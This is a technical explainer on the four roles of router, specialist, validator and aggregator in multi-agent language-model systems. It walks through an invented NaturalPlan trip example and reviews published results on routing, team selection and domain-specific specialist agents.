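# Router, specialist, validator and aggregator roles in multi-agent language-model systems

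## The four roles, shown on one planning task

A multi-agent language-model system answers one request by calling a language model several times, with different instructions for each call. Anthropic's guide *Building multi-agent systems* (2026) defines it as several model instances that run with separate conversation contexts and are coordinated by ordinary code. One common design has four roles. A router reads the request and directs it, specialists work on it, a validator checks the result, and an aggregator writes the final answer. Developers have built such systems for planning, software, medical consultation and research. Whether this division works better than a single well-instructed agent is still disputed, and much of the evidence on the exact four-role design comes from small or older models.

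The smallest unit is the call, in which a program sends the model a block of text and the model returns another. Nothing carries over to the next call unless the program sends it again. The input is called the context, and it contains instructions, the user's request, and any documents or earlier results the program adds. An agent is a model called with its own instructions, context and sometimes tools, such as a search engine or a way to run code, to do one job. The underlying model is the agent's backbone. Several agents may share a backbone, so a team of seven agents can be one model running under seven sets of instructions.

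A handoff happens when the program copies one agent's output into another agent's context. The communication graph maps these handoffs, with an arrow from each agent to every agent that receives its output. If the graph has no loops, the program can run it level by level, simultaneously calling every agent whose inputs are ready. The final text often goes to a parser, a program that extracts the answer for scoring or use. The parser requires an exact form, called the output contract, so a correct answer in the wrong form can score zero.

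### The roles and their other names

*Roles with Rails* (Ge and Guo, 2026) labels every agent in its system as a router, a specialist, a validator or an aggregator. A router classifies the task, extracts its requirements, or chooses which agents or models will work on it. The paper's routers mostly do the first two, which is why its formal part calls the type "Setup". A specialist solves one part of a task or one kind of task. A validator checks a draft and accepts it, flags it or repairs it. An aggregator turns the other agents' outputs into one answer. An aggregator that must also write that answer in the form the parser expects is a final-format aggregator.

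Few other sources use exactly these terms. *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) lists a leader or coordinator, a worker or executor, and a critic or evaluator, plus a memory keeper and a communication facilitator, which have no counterpart among the four. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls the trio of orchestrator, worker and critic a de facto standard. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) uses orchestrator, subagent and verifier. *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* (Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) separates a verifier, which evaluates output without changing it, from a refiner, which changes it. This distinction matters for security because an agent that can rewrite output is more dangerous than one that can only object to it.

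| Source | Router | Specialist | Validator | Aggregator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | leader, coordinator | worker, executor | critic, evaluator | no separate role |
| *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* | orchestrator | worker | critic | no separate role |
| Anthropic | orchestrator | subagent | verifier | the orchestrator again |
| Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt | planner, orchestrator | executor | verifier, refiner | no separate role |

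The match is loose in two places. First, an orchestrator or planner does more than a router, because it breaks the task into steps, hands them out, and may keep directing the work until the end. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (2026), for example, uses a Manager as the routing node. The Manager reviews work during the run and, in one of the two versions tested, can force a worker to redo a step. Second, the last column is a loose fit because many builders have no separate aggregator, and the orchestrator that gave out the work also collects it.

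When builders do give the last step to a separate agent, they tend to keep its job narrow. In Anthropic's research system, a lead agent combines the subagents' findings, and then a citation agent only finds the places in the report that need a source. *OrgAgent* (2026), which arranges its agents like a company, has one agent that fits the response to the required answer format and another that checks the format without reasoning about the task. Agents in this position are commonly called synthesizers, finalizers or formatters. A legal-advice system in the survey by Liu and colleagues has all four roles under office titles: a receptionist clarifies the query and routes it, a lawyer advises, a secretary summarizes the consultation, and a boss evaluates it.

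These designs go back to a few systems from 2023 and 2024. According to Ge and Guo, CAMEL (2023) studied societies of role-playing agents, and AutoGen (2023) gave programmers a framework for conversations among agents. HuggingGPT (2023) had ChatGPT use other models hosted on Hugging Face. MetaGPT (2024) was modeled on a software firm, with agents acting as product manager, architect and engineer. In most of these systems, the developer chose the roles in advance and they didn't change during a run. Some of the terms for these roles came later. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt point out that AutoGen and similar frameworks do not explicitly define the planner, executor and verifier roles that analysts now find in them.

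Builders give several reasons for dividing the work. One is that each agent can have focused instructions. Anthropic observes that a support agent should be patient and a code reviewer critical, and that an agent with 20 or more tools often struggles to pick the right one. Separate contexts also keep irrelevant detail away from other agents. In Anthropic's example, an agent that looks up an order takes in more than 2,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) and passes on only the 50 to 100 that matter. Agents working in parallel can search more ground, which Anthropic presents as a gain in thoroughness more than speed. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* favors a separate critic because models are biased when they grade their own output, and *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* likewise separates drafting from critique so that one model cannot confirm its own hallucinations.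 Some builders hope to lower costs, and Liu and colleagues describe routers trained to pick agents for efficiency as well as performance, but in Anthropic's tests multi-agent versions typically used 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent. Builders also value traceability, and Liu and colleagues credit hand-made pipelines with interpretability and modularity. The last reason is stability. *Rethinking Scientific Discovery in the Agentic Era* (2026) argues that a coordinator can stay much the same while the specialists' tools change, and an agent devoted to the output format extends that stability to the answer.

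### NaturalPlan and its scores

A planning benchmark shows the roles more clearly than definitions can. *NATURAL PLAN* (Zheng, Mishra et al., 2024) contains 3,600 everyday scheduling problems in plain English, divided into three sets. Each prompt includes the relevant output from Google Flights, Google Maps or Google Calendar, so the benchmark tests planning without requiring the model to use tools.

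- **Trip planning** (1,600 problems) asks for an itinerary through 3 to 10 European cities. Each city has a required stay of 2 to 7 days, some have dates attached (a friend to meet, a conference), and only direct flights are allowed.
- **Meeting planning** (1,000 problems) asks for a day's route that meets as many friends as possible, given where each friend will be, when, for how long, and the travel times between places.
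- **Calendar scheduling** (1,000 problems) asks for a free slot of half an hour or an hour, either for 2 to 7 people on one day or for two people across 1 to 5 working days.

For trips and calendar slots, Zheng and colleagues added constraints until only one solution remained, which makes scoring simple. They showed each model five solved examples so that its answer would follow the same template, then used regular expressions (text-search patterns) to extract the details, which for a trip are the day, origin and destination of each flight. An answer counts as correct only if every extracted detail matches the key. Zheng and colleagues reported only this exact score.

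Ge and Guo added a partial score for their own experiments. For a trip, it is the share of days on which the plan puts the traveller in the same city as the key does:

partial score = (days with the right city) ÷ (total days in the trip)

If the response contains several itineraries, the best one counts. For meetings, the partial score is the number of valid meetings divided by the number in the key, capped at 1, and valid meetings after an invalid step still count. The exact score for meetings stops counting at the first error and requires the full number in the key. A calendar slot is either right or wrong, so its two scores are the same. A system can put the traveller in the right city on most days and still get an exact score of zero, so the difference between the scores matters when reading results.

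In 2024, Zheng and colleagues tested five models on the benchmark. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 34.8% on trips, GPT-4 31.1% and GPT-4o 3.7%, and all five models scored below 5% on ten-city trips. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) has since reported 98.4% on trips for Gemini-3-flash working alone, averaged over three runs of 50 problems, with GPT-5-mini judging the answers.

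In the same table, GPT-5.4 scores only 5.3% on trips, compared with 85.3% on meetings and 82.9% on calendars. One counting rule probably explains the gap. NaturalPlan counts the day of a flight as a day in both cities, but when La Malfa and colleagues inspected the answers by hand, they found that GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini count it only in the city of departure. GPT-5.4 very likely does the same. If so, its trip score is a poor measure of whether it can plan a trip.

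A trip through *n* cities has *n* − 1 flights, and each flight day counts toward two stays, so the length of the trip is the sum of the stays minus (*n* − 1). NaturalPlan's sample prompts do not state this rule, but readers can infer it from the numbers. One sample specifies stays of 6, 5 and 5 days in a 14-day trip. The stays total 16 days, so they fit only if the two flight days count twice.

### One trip through seven agents

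Ge and Guo designed a graph for NaturalPlan by hand, as a fixed baseline for their main subject, a self-editing system. The graph has seven agents on five levels, connected by twelve arrows. Every agent receives the original task and the messages from its incoming arrows.

| Level | Agent | Role | Receives messages from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Task & Contract Parser | router | nobody |
| 2 | Trip, Calendar and Meeting Specialists | specialists | the router |
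| 3 | Candidate Synthesizer | aggregator | the router and all three specialists |
| 4 | Cross-Task Auditor | validator | the router and the synthesizer |
| 5 | NaturalPlan Format Finalizer | final-format aggregator | the router, the synthesizer and the auditor |

The level 1 agent has the same name as the parser that scores the answer, but the two are unrelated, so "router" is a clearer name for the agent. The graph has two aggregators. The synthesizer reduces several outputs to one, and the finalizer then puts the result into its required form.

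The agents and their instructions below are Ge and Guo's. The trip and all the outputs are invented for illustration, and no model produced them. The numbers draw on worked examples in the prompts that Ge and Guo wrote for their self-editing system, which include the sum 2 + 2 + 3 − 2 = 5 and a journey from Oslo to Vienna.

The request is for five days in three cities, with two days in Oslo, two in Vienna and three in Rome. Direct flights connect Oslo with Vienna and Vienna with Rome. The traveller has a conference in Oslo on days 1 and 2. Without the conference, the trip could also start in Rome and end in Oslo, so the problem would have two answers.

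**The router** goes first, and Ge and Guo instruct it to classify the task as trip, calendar or meeting planning, to extract the hard constraints and the format of the final answer, and not to solve anything. In this invented example, it produces a short sheet: trip planning; two days in Oslo, two in Vienna and three in Rome; five days in total, with flight days counted for both cities; two flight connections; a conference in Oslo on days 1 and 2; answer in visit lines and flight lines only. All six other agents receive this sheet.

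**The three specialists** then run in parallel. Each handles one kind of NaturalPlan problem, and the program calls all three regardless of the router's output. The calendar and meeting specialists, as instructed, return a line that begins NOT_APPLICABLE. Only the trip specialist does any planning. It correctly puts Oslo first, because of the conference, and Vienna in the middle, because no flight connects Oslo and Rome. But it gets the dates wrong by starting the stay in each new city on the day after the flight.

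| Day | The specialist's draft | Correct plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Oslo | Oslo |
| 2 | Oslo, evening flight to Vienna | Oslo and Vienna |
| 3 | Vienna | Vienna and Rome |
| 4 | Vienna, evening flight to Rome | Rome |
| 5 | Rome | Rome |
| 6 | Rome | |
| 7 | Rome | |

The draft plan takes seven days for a five-day trip, although each stay has the length the traveller asked for, both flights exist, and the conference fits. The error follows the same convention that La Malfa and colleagues found in the GPT-5 models, and a human traveller who lands late at night might count the same way. The trip specialist's prompt contains the correct rule and an explicit warning against starting on the following day. Instructions make errors less likely but don't rule them out, so the design includes a checking stage for those that remain.

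**The synthesizer** must pick the branch that applies, ignore the other two, and produce a single candidate. Its instructions let it repair an incomplete output. In the example, the draft is complete but wrong, and the synthesizer passes it on unchanged.

**The auditor** checks the candidate against both the original task and the router's sheet. For trips, Ge and Guo give it a list of checks: every city is present, stays are correct, flights are real, dates are respected, flight days are shared between cities, and the final day is correct. The last two checks fail. The draft ends on day 7, two days late, which is one extra day for each of the trip's two flights. The auditor recomputes the dates from the start. A stay that begins on day *S* and lasts *D* days ends on day *S* + *D* − 1, and the next stay begins that same day. Oslo runs from day 1 to day 2, Vienna from day 2 to day 3, and Rome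 from day 3 to day 5.

This graph has no loops, so the auditor makes the correction itself, once, instead of sending the draft back to the trip specialist. No other validator checks the correction. In the generator-verifier pattern that Anthropic describes, a rejected draft returns to its author with feedback, and the cycle repeats until the verifier accepts a version or the attempts run out. In Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt's terms, the auditor is both a verifier and a refiner.

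A check can also introduce errors on this point. Zheng and colleagues report a case where they asked models to look for errors in a trip plan that was already correct. Gemini 1.5 Pro flagged the use of one day for both visiting Helsinki and flying to Barcelona, which the benchmark requires, and replaced the plan with an incorrect one. GPT-4 flagged the trip as too long and cut a day from each of two stays. An auditor with the wrong convention for counting days would have approved the seven-day draft's way of counting and changed the correct plan.

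**The finalizer** comes last. Suppose the auditor has written a sentence about the two surplus days and then the corrected itinerary. Ge and Guo instruct the finalizer to output only lines of two kinds for a trip, with no heading, analysis or alternatives. It drops the sentence and leaves this:

```
**Day 1-2:** Visit Oslo for 2 days.
**Day 2:** Fly from Oslo to Vienna.
**Day 2-3:** Visit Vienna for 2 days.
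**Day 3:** Fly from Vienna to Rome.
**Day 3-5:** Visit Rome for 3 days.
```

Ge and Guo's exact scorer calculates each stay from the flight days and the end of the trip, rather than from the number of days stated in the visit line. A stay is the day of leaving minus the day of arrival, plus one. Flights on days 2 and 3 and an end on day 5 give stays of 2, 2 and 3, which match the key. The specialist's draft has flights on days 2 and 4 and ends on day 7, which gives stays of 2, 3 and 4, so its exact score is zero even though its visit lines list 2, 2 and 3. Its partial score depends on which city the key assigns to a flight day. The draft matches the key on four of the five days if the key uses the departure city, and on two if it uses the arrival city.

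Removing surplus text also affects the score, because the exact scorer reads flight statements in the order they appear. If the auditor had quoted the faulty itinerary before correcting it, and both versions had reached the parser, the scorer would have read the flight on day 4 first and given zero to a response that contained the right plan. This is one reason Ge and Guo mark the finalizer as a protected role, which an automatic editing procedure may not delete.

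The finalizer can also pick the wrong itinerary, because it receives both the synthesizer's candidate and the auditor's version. In this example the synthesizer's candidate is wrong, and the final answer is right only because the finalizer picks the auditor's version. The finalizer's prompt in the seven-agent graph doesn't tell it to prefer that version. Ge and Guo also wrote a simpler pipeline for NaturalPlan, a straight chain of five agents, in which they instruct the finalizer to treat the validator's corrected candidate as the source of truth.

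## Routers: classifying the task and choosing who works on it

The router in the Oslo example only filled in a sheet about the task. It did not affect which agents worked on the trip, because Ge and Guo had fixed them when they drew the graph. Other developers use "router" for a component that chooses which agents take part or which backbone model serves a call. Evidence about one of these jobs is weak evidence about the other two, so they need separate names: task reading, agent selection and backbone selection.

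### Task reading

SERO, Ge and Guo's self-editing system, has one agent whose type in the code is "router". Like the router in the Oslo example, it only reads the task.

NaturalPlan tasks can be hard to classify from their wording. A calendar problem may ask the system to schedule a meeting, but "meeting planning" is a different subtask with a different output form. To resolve the ambiguity, the task text can include an appended marker that names the subtask, and the prompts require agents to trust the marker over the wording. Classifying a task with a marker is close to copying a phrase, so SERO's scores are poor evidence of how well a model sorts requests that arrive without one.

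Users' requests rarely state their task type. *SCX Router* (Stepanov, Smechov and colleagues, 2026) describes a small classifier, of about 0.6 billion parameters, for such requests. It scores candidate labels without generating text, and predicts the task type, the difficulty, the reasoning mode and the likely length of the answer. The worst confusion among its 28 task types was between labels that overlap in meaning, so Stepanov and colleagues sharpened the definitions. Under the new ones, analysis interprets evidence, reasoning derives conclusions, and problem solving proposes and validates a remedy. People would probably struggle to sort requests into those three as well. A developer can merge two labels without losing anything if the same agents would handle both.

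An agent that isn't typed as a router can also read the task. SERO's starting pool for OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems in mathematics and physics, has no agent of type "router". Instead, a specialist called the "Problem Formalizer" restates the givens, the unknown and the answer type, but must not solve the problem.

### Agent selection

SERO chooses its team with a formula and makes no model call to do it. A sentence encoder (a small model that turns text into a vector) encodes the task and every role's prompt, and the program measures how closely each prompt matches the task. It combines that similarity with the role's past credit, a running estimate of how much the score fell when the role was left out:

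score = α × (similarity of role prompt and task) + (1 − α) × (normalized past credit)

The program rescales credit to lie between 0 and 1 across the current pool. The weight α sets how much the wording of the prompt counts against the record. Take α = 0.5 as an illustration:

| Role | Similarity | Credit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.50 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.75 |

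Role B wins although its prompt is a worse match. Role A would overtake it only if α rose above about 0.78.

The highest-scoring roles join the team. Ge and Guo allowed five specialists with GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.5-flash-lite and three with Qwen3-8b. They reserved a separate slot for a validator, so that it would not compete with the specialists for a slot, and always added the aggregator. They did not reserve a slot for the task-reading agent.

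Both terms of the formula are crude. The similarity term compares wording, and a prompt can share a task's vocabulary without helping with the task. The credit term is one number per role, so a role that earned its credit on trip planning keeps it on calendar problems. Still, credit seems to matter. When Ge and Guo removed it from SERO on Gemini-2.5-flash-lite, the exact score on NaturalPlan fell from 57.3% to 44.1%, though the losses on their other two benchmarks were under two points. That was a single run, and credit also guides SERO's message order and its edits to the pool, so the drop can't be attributed to the formula alone.

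*Symphony-Coord* (Guan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) starts from a similar score and adds a measure of recent reliability, based on timeouts, errors, slow responses, and whether the agent's output kept to its contract. An agent with a good long-term average therefore ranks lower if it has recently been unreliable. The score is used only to produce a shortlist. From it, a learning rule picks the agent with the highest expected reward plus a bonus for uncertainty, so that agents with little record still get tried. The shortlist saves work, but if it leaves out the best agent, the learning rule cannot choose that agent. The paper's analysis treats this loss as a separate term.

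A fixed team size is wasteful on easy tasks, so *CERA-MoA* (Jiang, He and Fang, 2026) lets the size vary. Its main version has four agents that share one backbone, each with its own small set of trained weights. Before any agent responds, the router passes the query through a frozen model and takes the activations from the middle layer and from three-quarters of the way up. It uses these to compute a familiarity score between 0 and 1 for each agent. In training, an agent's score rises for queries on which it did better than the other active agents and falls for queries on which it did worse.

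At run time, the router sorts the agents by familiarity and adds them one at a time until their total reaches a threshold τ. If all four together fall short, all four run. With τ = 0.6 and some invented scores, the rule works like this:

| Familiarity scores, highest first | Running total | Agents that run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.7 | 1 |
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.4, then 0.7 | 2 |
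| 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 | 4 |

The agents answer independently, and a vote weighted by familiarity settles questions that have a definite answer. On Qwen3-4B, Jiang and colleagues compared this rule with fixed team sizes:

| Selection rule | Familiar benchmarks | New benchmarks | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 63.2% | 72.8% | 368 |
| Always the top agent | 61.4% | 70.1% | 326 |
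| Always the top two | 63.3% | 72.5% | 666 |

The threshold rule matches the top-two rule while using about 45% fewer tokens. It uses 13% more tokens than a single agent and scores two or three points higher.

Under this rule, three agents at 0.2 count for as much as one agent at 0.6, although all three weak agents may well be wrong. When an agent runs alone in training, Jiang and colleagues use its own reward as the signal, since there is no other agent to compare it with. If rewards are never negative, a lone agent's familiarity can rise after a success but can't fall after a failure. A bonus for agents that have received few queries works against the resulting lock-in during training.

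### Planning the route, or choosing it step by step

A router can also be a language model that writes a plan. *When LLMs Develop Languages* (Pei, Huang and Wang, 2026) describes a router that chooses among compact notations, which a model invents and then uses for reasoning in place of full sentences. Routing among role agents would work in much the same way. Each notation has a short profile of what it does well, how much computation it needs and where it fails. The router receives the query and the profiles, then writes a plan that specifies how many rounds to run, which notations to use in each, what to do with the intermediate responses, and when to stop. An easy query gets one call, while a harder one may get several parallel calls and a vote, or several rounds in which earlier responses become context for later ones.

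Pei and colleagues report three to six times fewer generated tokens than ordinary step-by-step reasoning at similar accuracy, on open models such as Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1. They rightly include the router's own output in this count, since a long plan can use up the tokens it was meant to save. However, their main measure leaves out input tokens, and the profiles add to the input. Much of the saving must come from the shorter notation, so the router cannot account for all of it.

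A plan made at the start can't respond to an error in the second call. Rajib, Zheng and Lou (2026), in *Learning What to Retain*, therefore make a new decision at every step:

1. The router compares the query and a shared memory with short descriptions of the available roles, and picks a role such as critic or debugger.
2. Given that role, it picks a backbone, so a hard step can go to a stronger model and a routine one to a cheaper model.
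3. A retrieval gate selects the earlier results that this agent should receive, which may be none.
4. The agent runs, and a write gate stores its result only if it looks relevant and adds something new.
5. A stopping rule examines the memory and either ends the run or starts another step, up to a fixed maximum.

An aggregator then writes the answer from the memory. Rajib and colleagues train the router and leave the backbones unchanged. They run each training query several times and score each run 1 for success or 0 for failure, minus a penalty for cost. Training makes the router more likely to repeat choices from the better runs. The stopping rule learns from the same score, which favors an extra step only if it improves accuracy enough to offset its cost. Across five benchmarks in mathematics, coding and general knowledge, the method averaged 2.44 points above the strongest alternative,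 a router that receives the full history of the run. On HumanEval, a coding benchmark, it also cost 31.9% less than that alternative.

### Backbone selection

The broadest comparison of routers concerns the choice of backbone. Feng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMRouter*, gave a range of routers the same 18 open-weight models, from 7 billion to 671 billion parameters, with input prices from $0.05 to $1.25 per million tokens. The pool includes Llama 3, Qwen2.5, GPT-OSS and DeepSeek-V3.1, and no proprietary frontier model. Two simple baselines always call the smallest or the largest model. These are some of the scores when only quality counts:

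| Router | How it chooses | General text tasks | Average of seven test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest model | always the same | 57.6 | 37.9 |
| Largest model | always the same | 70.3 | 38.7 |
| EloRouter | always the model with the best past record | 64.2 | 44.7 |
| SVMRouter | a standard classifier applied to the query | 74.2 | 45.1 |
| GraphRouter | predicts each model's quality from a graph of past results | 80.5 | 45.5 |
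| RouterDC | learns to match queries to the models that solve them | 80.6 | 36.3 |
| Router-R1 | a 3-billion-parameter model that consults others over several rounds | 35.6 | 22.3 |

Feng and colleagues report a 14.6% relative gain over the strongest fixed model, which matches RouterDC's lead over the largest model on general text. Learned routing shows less of an advantage in the averages. EloRouter ignores the query but still comes within 0.8 points of GraphRouter, the best router overall. On the six test sets other than general text, EloRouter is ahead, with a mean of 41.4 against 39.6. The largest model is a poor proxy for the best one, and much of the apparent gain from routing comes from comparison with a weak baseline.

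The averages also need careful reading, because they give 27 video questions the same weight as 3,729 general text questions. On general text, where there is the most evidence, GraphRouter scores 16 points higher than EloRouter, so choosing a model for each query helped substantially there.

Router-R1 and two similar multi-round routers averaged 22 to 23, far below the score from always calling the smallest model. All three used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to split up the query and combine the answers. When a router also does this work, it can limit the system to its own level of performance, even if the models it calls are strong.

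Router rankings change when cost is considered alongside quality. When Feng and colleagues put a weight of 0.8 on cost and 0.2 on quality, RouterDC fell from first to tenth of eleven on general text. On vision tasks, MLPRouter, a small neural network, ranked near the bottom when only quality counted but ranked best once cost had a weight of 0.4 or more. Always calling the largest model was the most expensive policy and gave mediocre results, because smaller models solved many of the queries it failed on.

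Feng and colleagues also had the routers choose a backbone model for every call inside a multi-agent system, using five communication graphs. The best router averaged 76.5%, compared with 75.3% for EloRouter and 71.5% for using the largest model on every call. GraphRouter, which did best on single queries, came last at 69.2%. The routers had been trained on ordinary queries, which look quite different from instructions to a planner or a verifier. The graph closest to the four-role design has a planner, three executors and a summarizer. On that graph, only one of the seven routers beat the largest model, by one point.

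### What a wrong route costs

Routing errors put a limit on everything downstream:

accuracy = P(right route) × accuracy on the right route + P(wrong route) × accuracy after a misroute

If a router picks the right specialist 90% of the time, and the right specialist solves 80% of its tasks while a wrong one solves 20%, the system solves 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of tasks. A single general agent that solves 75% would do better, even though every specialist beats it on the tasks that specialist is meant for. With these numbers, the router has to be right about 92% of the time for the system to match the general agent.

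NaturalPlan penalizes misrouting more heavily because each subtask has its own output format. If the system answers a calendar problem with a list of travel steps, the parser finds no time slot and the score is zero. The second term of the formula is then zero, so the system's accuracy cannot exceed the router's.

Letting specialists decline tasks can guard against routing errors, but its value depends on who decides that a task is out of scope. In the seven-agent graph from the Oslo example, each specialist must answer NOT_APPLICABLE if *the router* did not assign the task to its type. Suppose the router mistakes a calendar problem for meeting planning. The calendar specialist then declines, the meeting specialist produces a route, and the synthesizer also follows the router's classification. Running all three specialists in parallel doesn't prevent this error, and it uses two calls that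 return only refusals. In SERO's own pool, Ge and Guo instead prompted each specialist to check the task itself, or its marker, and answer "not a trip task" or the like if it doesn't match. The right specialist may then still work on the task when the router misclassifies it, and the aggregator can use its output because it also identifies the subtask from the original text.

Parallel routes are a safeguard when each one actually attempts the task and a later component can tell good attempts from bad ones. The threshold rule in CERA-MoA uses parallel routes selectively, running every agent when a query is unfamiliar to all of them.

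Falling back to a general agent reduces the accuracy lost to misrouting. In the example above, if a wrongly chosen specialist always declines and the task then goes to the general agent, accuracy rises to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.75 = 79.5%. If the specialist declines only half the time, accuracy is about 77%, still above the general agent alone. Some routers build the fallback into the choice of backbone model. AutoMix, one of the designs in Feng and colleagues' library, has a small model draft an answer, checks the draft, and sends the query to a larger model if the check fails. This corrects a bad first choice only when the check catches it, and the draft and the check cost money on every query.

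### When a router is worth its cost

A router can raise accuracy only if the candidates are good at different things and the query contains enough information to choose between them. If one model is best at nearly everything, choosing by query gains little. On a selected set of 1,000 tasks, Stepanov and colleagues' router scored 0.707 and the strongest fixed model scored 0.696, a difference of about 11 tasks. When Feng and colleagues collected preferences from 15 people on Slack, a router that modelled the individual user agreed with them 83.1% of the time, compared with 82.2% for EloRouter, which always makes the same choice. A developer should therefore find the best single model on the actual workload before building a router and use it as the baseline, because beating the largest or the average model is very weak evidence that routing helps.

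Savings are easier to achieve. If a strong call costs *s*, a weak call costs *w*, the router costs *r*, and a share *q* of queries can go to the weak model, routing is cheaper when *r* < *q* × (*s* − *w*). With *s* = 10, *w* = 1 and a small classifier at *r* = 0.5, routing saves money when more than about 6% of queries go to the weak model. If the router is itself a large model and costs 3, the share must exceed a third. It must be higher still in long conversations, because a model that takes over partway may have to reprocess all the earlier turns. Stepanov and colleagues include this cost in the routing decision, so their system can stay with a slightly worse model when switching would cost too much.

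Some requests need routing regardless of its effect on accuracy. A privacy rule may forbid sending a document to a provider in another region, or a task may need a tool that only some models can use. Stepanov and colleagues use ordinary code, not the learned classifier, to remove ineligible models. The router uses the classifier's scores only to choose among the rest.

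## Specialists: what narrowing an agent's job changes

A router depends on differences in ability between specialists, which developers can create by varying their prompts, context, tools, backbones or further training. In Ge and Guo's seven-agent graph, the three specialists share a backbone and receive the same input, so only their prompts differ. According to Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code*, a custom subagent has its own context window, system prompt and tool permissions, and optionally its own model. CERA-MoA specializes its four agents through training.

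| What differs | How it could raise accuracy | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | supplies a rule or method the model might not apply by itself | few |
| Context | removes distracting text, or lets a team read more than fits in one window | many, if several agents read in parallel |
| Tools | bring in facts or exact results the model can't reliably produce | depends on the tool's output |
| Backbone | covers another model's weak areas | none in itself |
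| Training | makes a skill reliable without long instructions | none at run time |

Dividing the work usually also adds model calls, which can raise accuracy without any specialization. Six identical agents get six attempts at a problem, but one agent could make six attempts with the same number of tokens. Better results from a team of specialists are therefore evidence for specialization only if the single agent was allowed a similar number of tokens, and even then something else about the team may explain them.

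### Role names and role knowledge

Some role prompts give the model new information, and others only name a role. Ge and Guo's prompt for the trip specialist includes the rule for counting flight days, which some models otherwise get wrong, whereas "you are an expert travel planner" contains no facts about travel.

Guan and colleagues made five agents from one model, DeepSeek-V3-0324, by giving it five different system prompts. Each agent answers in a single call, without tools, and all five use the same output format. On GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, their router chose among the five agents, first to plan a solution and then to carry out its steps.

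| Role prompt | Share of plans | Share of steps |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 59% | 7% |
| Mathematics, with checking | 38% | 41% |
| Writing code | 3% | 16% |
| Retrieval and evidence | 0% | 14% |
| Writing and summarizing | 0% | 22% |

The router settled into a division of labor, but these figures measure shares of calls, not accuracy. The router also favors agents whose stated abilities resemble the text of the subtask, so it is more likely to send planning subtasks to the agent with the planning prompt. The math steps are more telling, because the writing agent handled 22% of them and the retrieval agent, which had nothing to retrieve from, handled 14%. All five prompts probably left the model able to do school arithmetic. The agents also differ slightly in sampling temperature and output limit, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the prompts.

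In *Unified-MAS*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested several automatic team builders on TravelPlanner, a benchmark of trip planning under constraints. One of them, EvoAgent, invents its own experts for each task, but Lin and colleagues found that its agents for a set of legal cases had names like "Expert1" and "Expert2" and little legal content. Another, AFlow, normally arranges generic agents, such as one that reasons step by step. Lin and colleagues replaced these with agents written for travel planning and kept the same backbone.

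| Backbone | Plain model | EvoAgent | AFlow, generic agents | AFlow, travel agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 38.3% | 41.1% | 39.4% | 48.3% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 3.9% | 3.9% | 5.0% | 14.4% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 2.2% | 1.7% | 3.3% | 5.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8.3% | 5.0% | 12.2% | 22.2% |

EvoAgent's experts beat the plain model on only one of the four backbones, although they cost far more to run, while the travel agents helped on all four. Across four builders, four backbones and four benchmarks (travel, health, law and finance), average gains from domain-specific agents ranged from 6.3 to 15.5 points. Higher spending can't explain these gains, since AFlow's average running cost rose only from $7.56 to $7.73 on GPT-5-Mini and fell by two-thirds on DeepSeek-V3.2.

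Gemini-3-Pro wrote the new agents after searching Google, GitHub and Google Scholar for methods used in the field. Over ten rounds, Lin and colleagues then measured how much each agent's output raised the probability that a model gave to the correct answer, and had the weakest agent rewritten. The agents therefore contained retrieved material, lessons from solved examples and the judgment of a strong model. AFlow could also arrange them differently from the generic agents. The experiment is good evidence for putting domain knowledge into prompts, but it doesn't show whether that knowledge has to be spread over several agents.

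### Separate contexts and parallel search

Anthropic's research system specializes its agents mostly by context, meaning that its subagents do the same kind of work on different material. A lead agent splits a question and gives the parts to subagents, which search simultaneously and return condensed findings. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, published in June 2025, reports that Claude Opus 4 leading a group of Claude Sonnet 4 subagents outperformed Claude Opus 4 alone by 90.2% on an internal test. One example task was to list every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The multi-agent system divided up the companies and found the answers, while the single agent searched one step at a time and failed.

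The subagents ran on a weaker model than the single agent did, so a better model can't explain the gain, but greater token use might. Anthropic found that its agents typically use about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and its multi-agent systems about 15 times as many, which is nearly four times as many as a single agent. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance. Anthropic says that multi-agent systems work mainly because they help use enough tokens on the problem. It doesn't report a run in which the single agent could use as many tokens as the team.

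Separate contexts are still useful because an agent that searches in sequence eventually fills its window and then has trouble using a larger token budget well. Separate windows let a system use more tokens than one window can hold, and running subagents and their tool calls in parallel cut research time by up to 90% on complex queries. But the models in this test are now several generations old. Anthropic also found that moving from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 improved results more than doubling the token budget on Sonnet 3.7 did, so the 2025 gain is a poor guide to how much a current model would gain from the same design.

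### Tools

In *An LLM-Based Assistance System for Intuitive and Flexible Capability-Based Planning*, Vieira da Silva, König and Gehlhoff (2026) built an assistant for a modular factory with a router and five specialists. They rejected a single large prompt because instructions for different jobs interfere with each other and irrelevant text dilutes the relevant text. Each specialist has a focused prompt, only the information it needs, and its own tools, which can provide what extra reasoning can't reliably supply.

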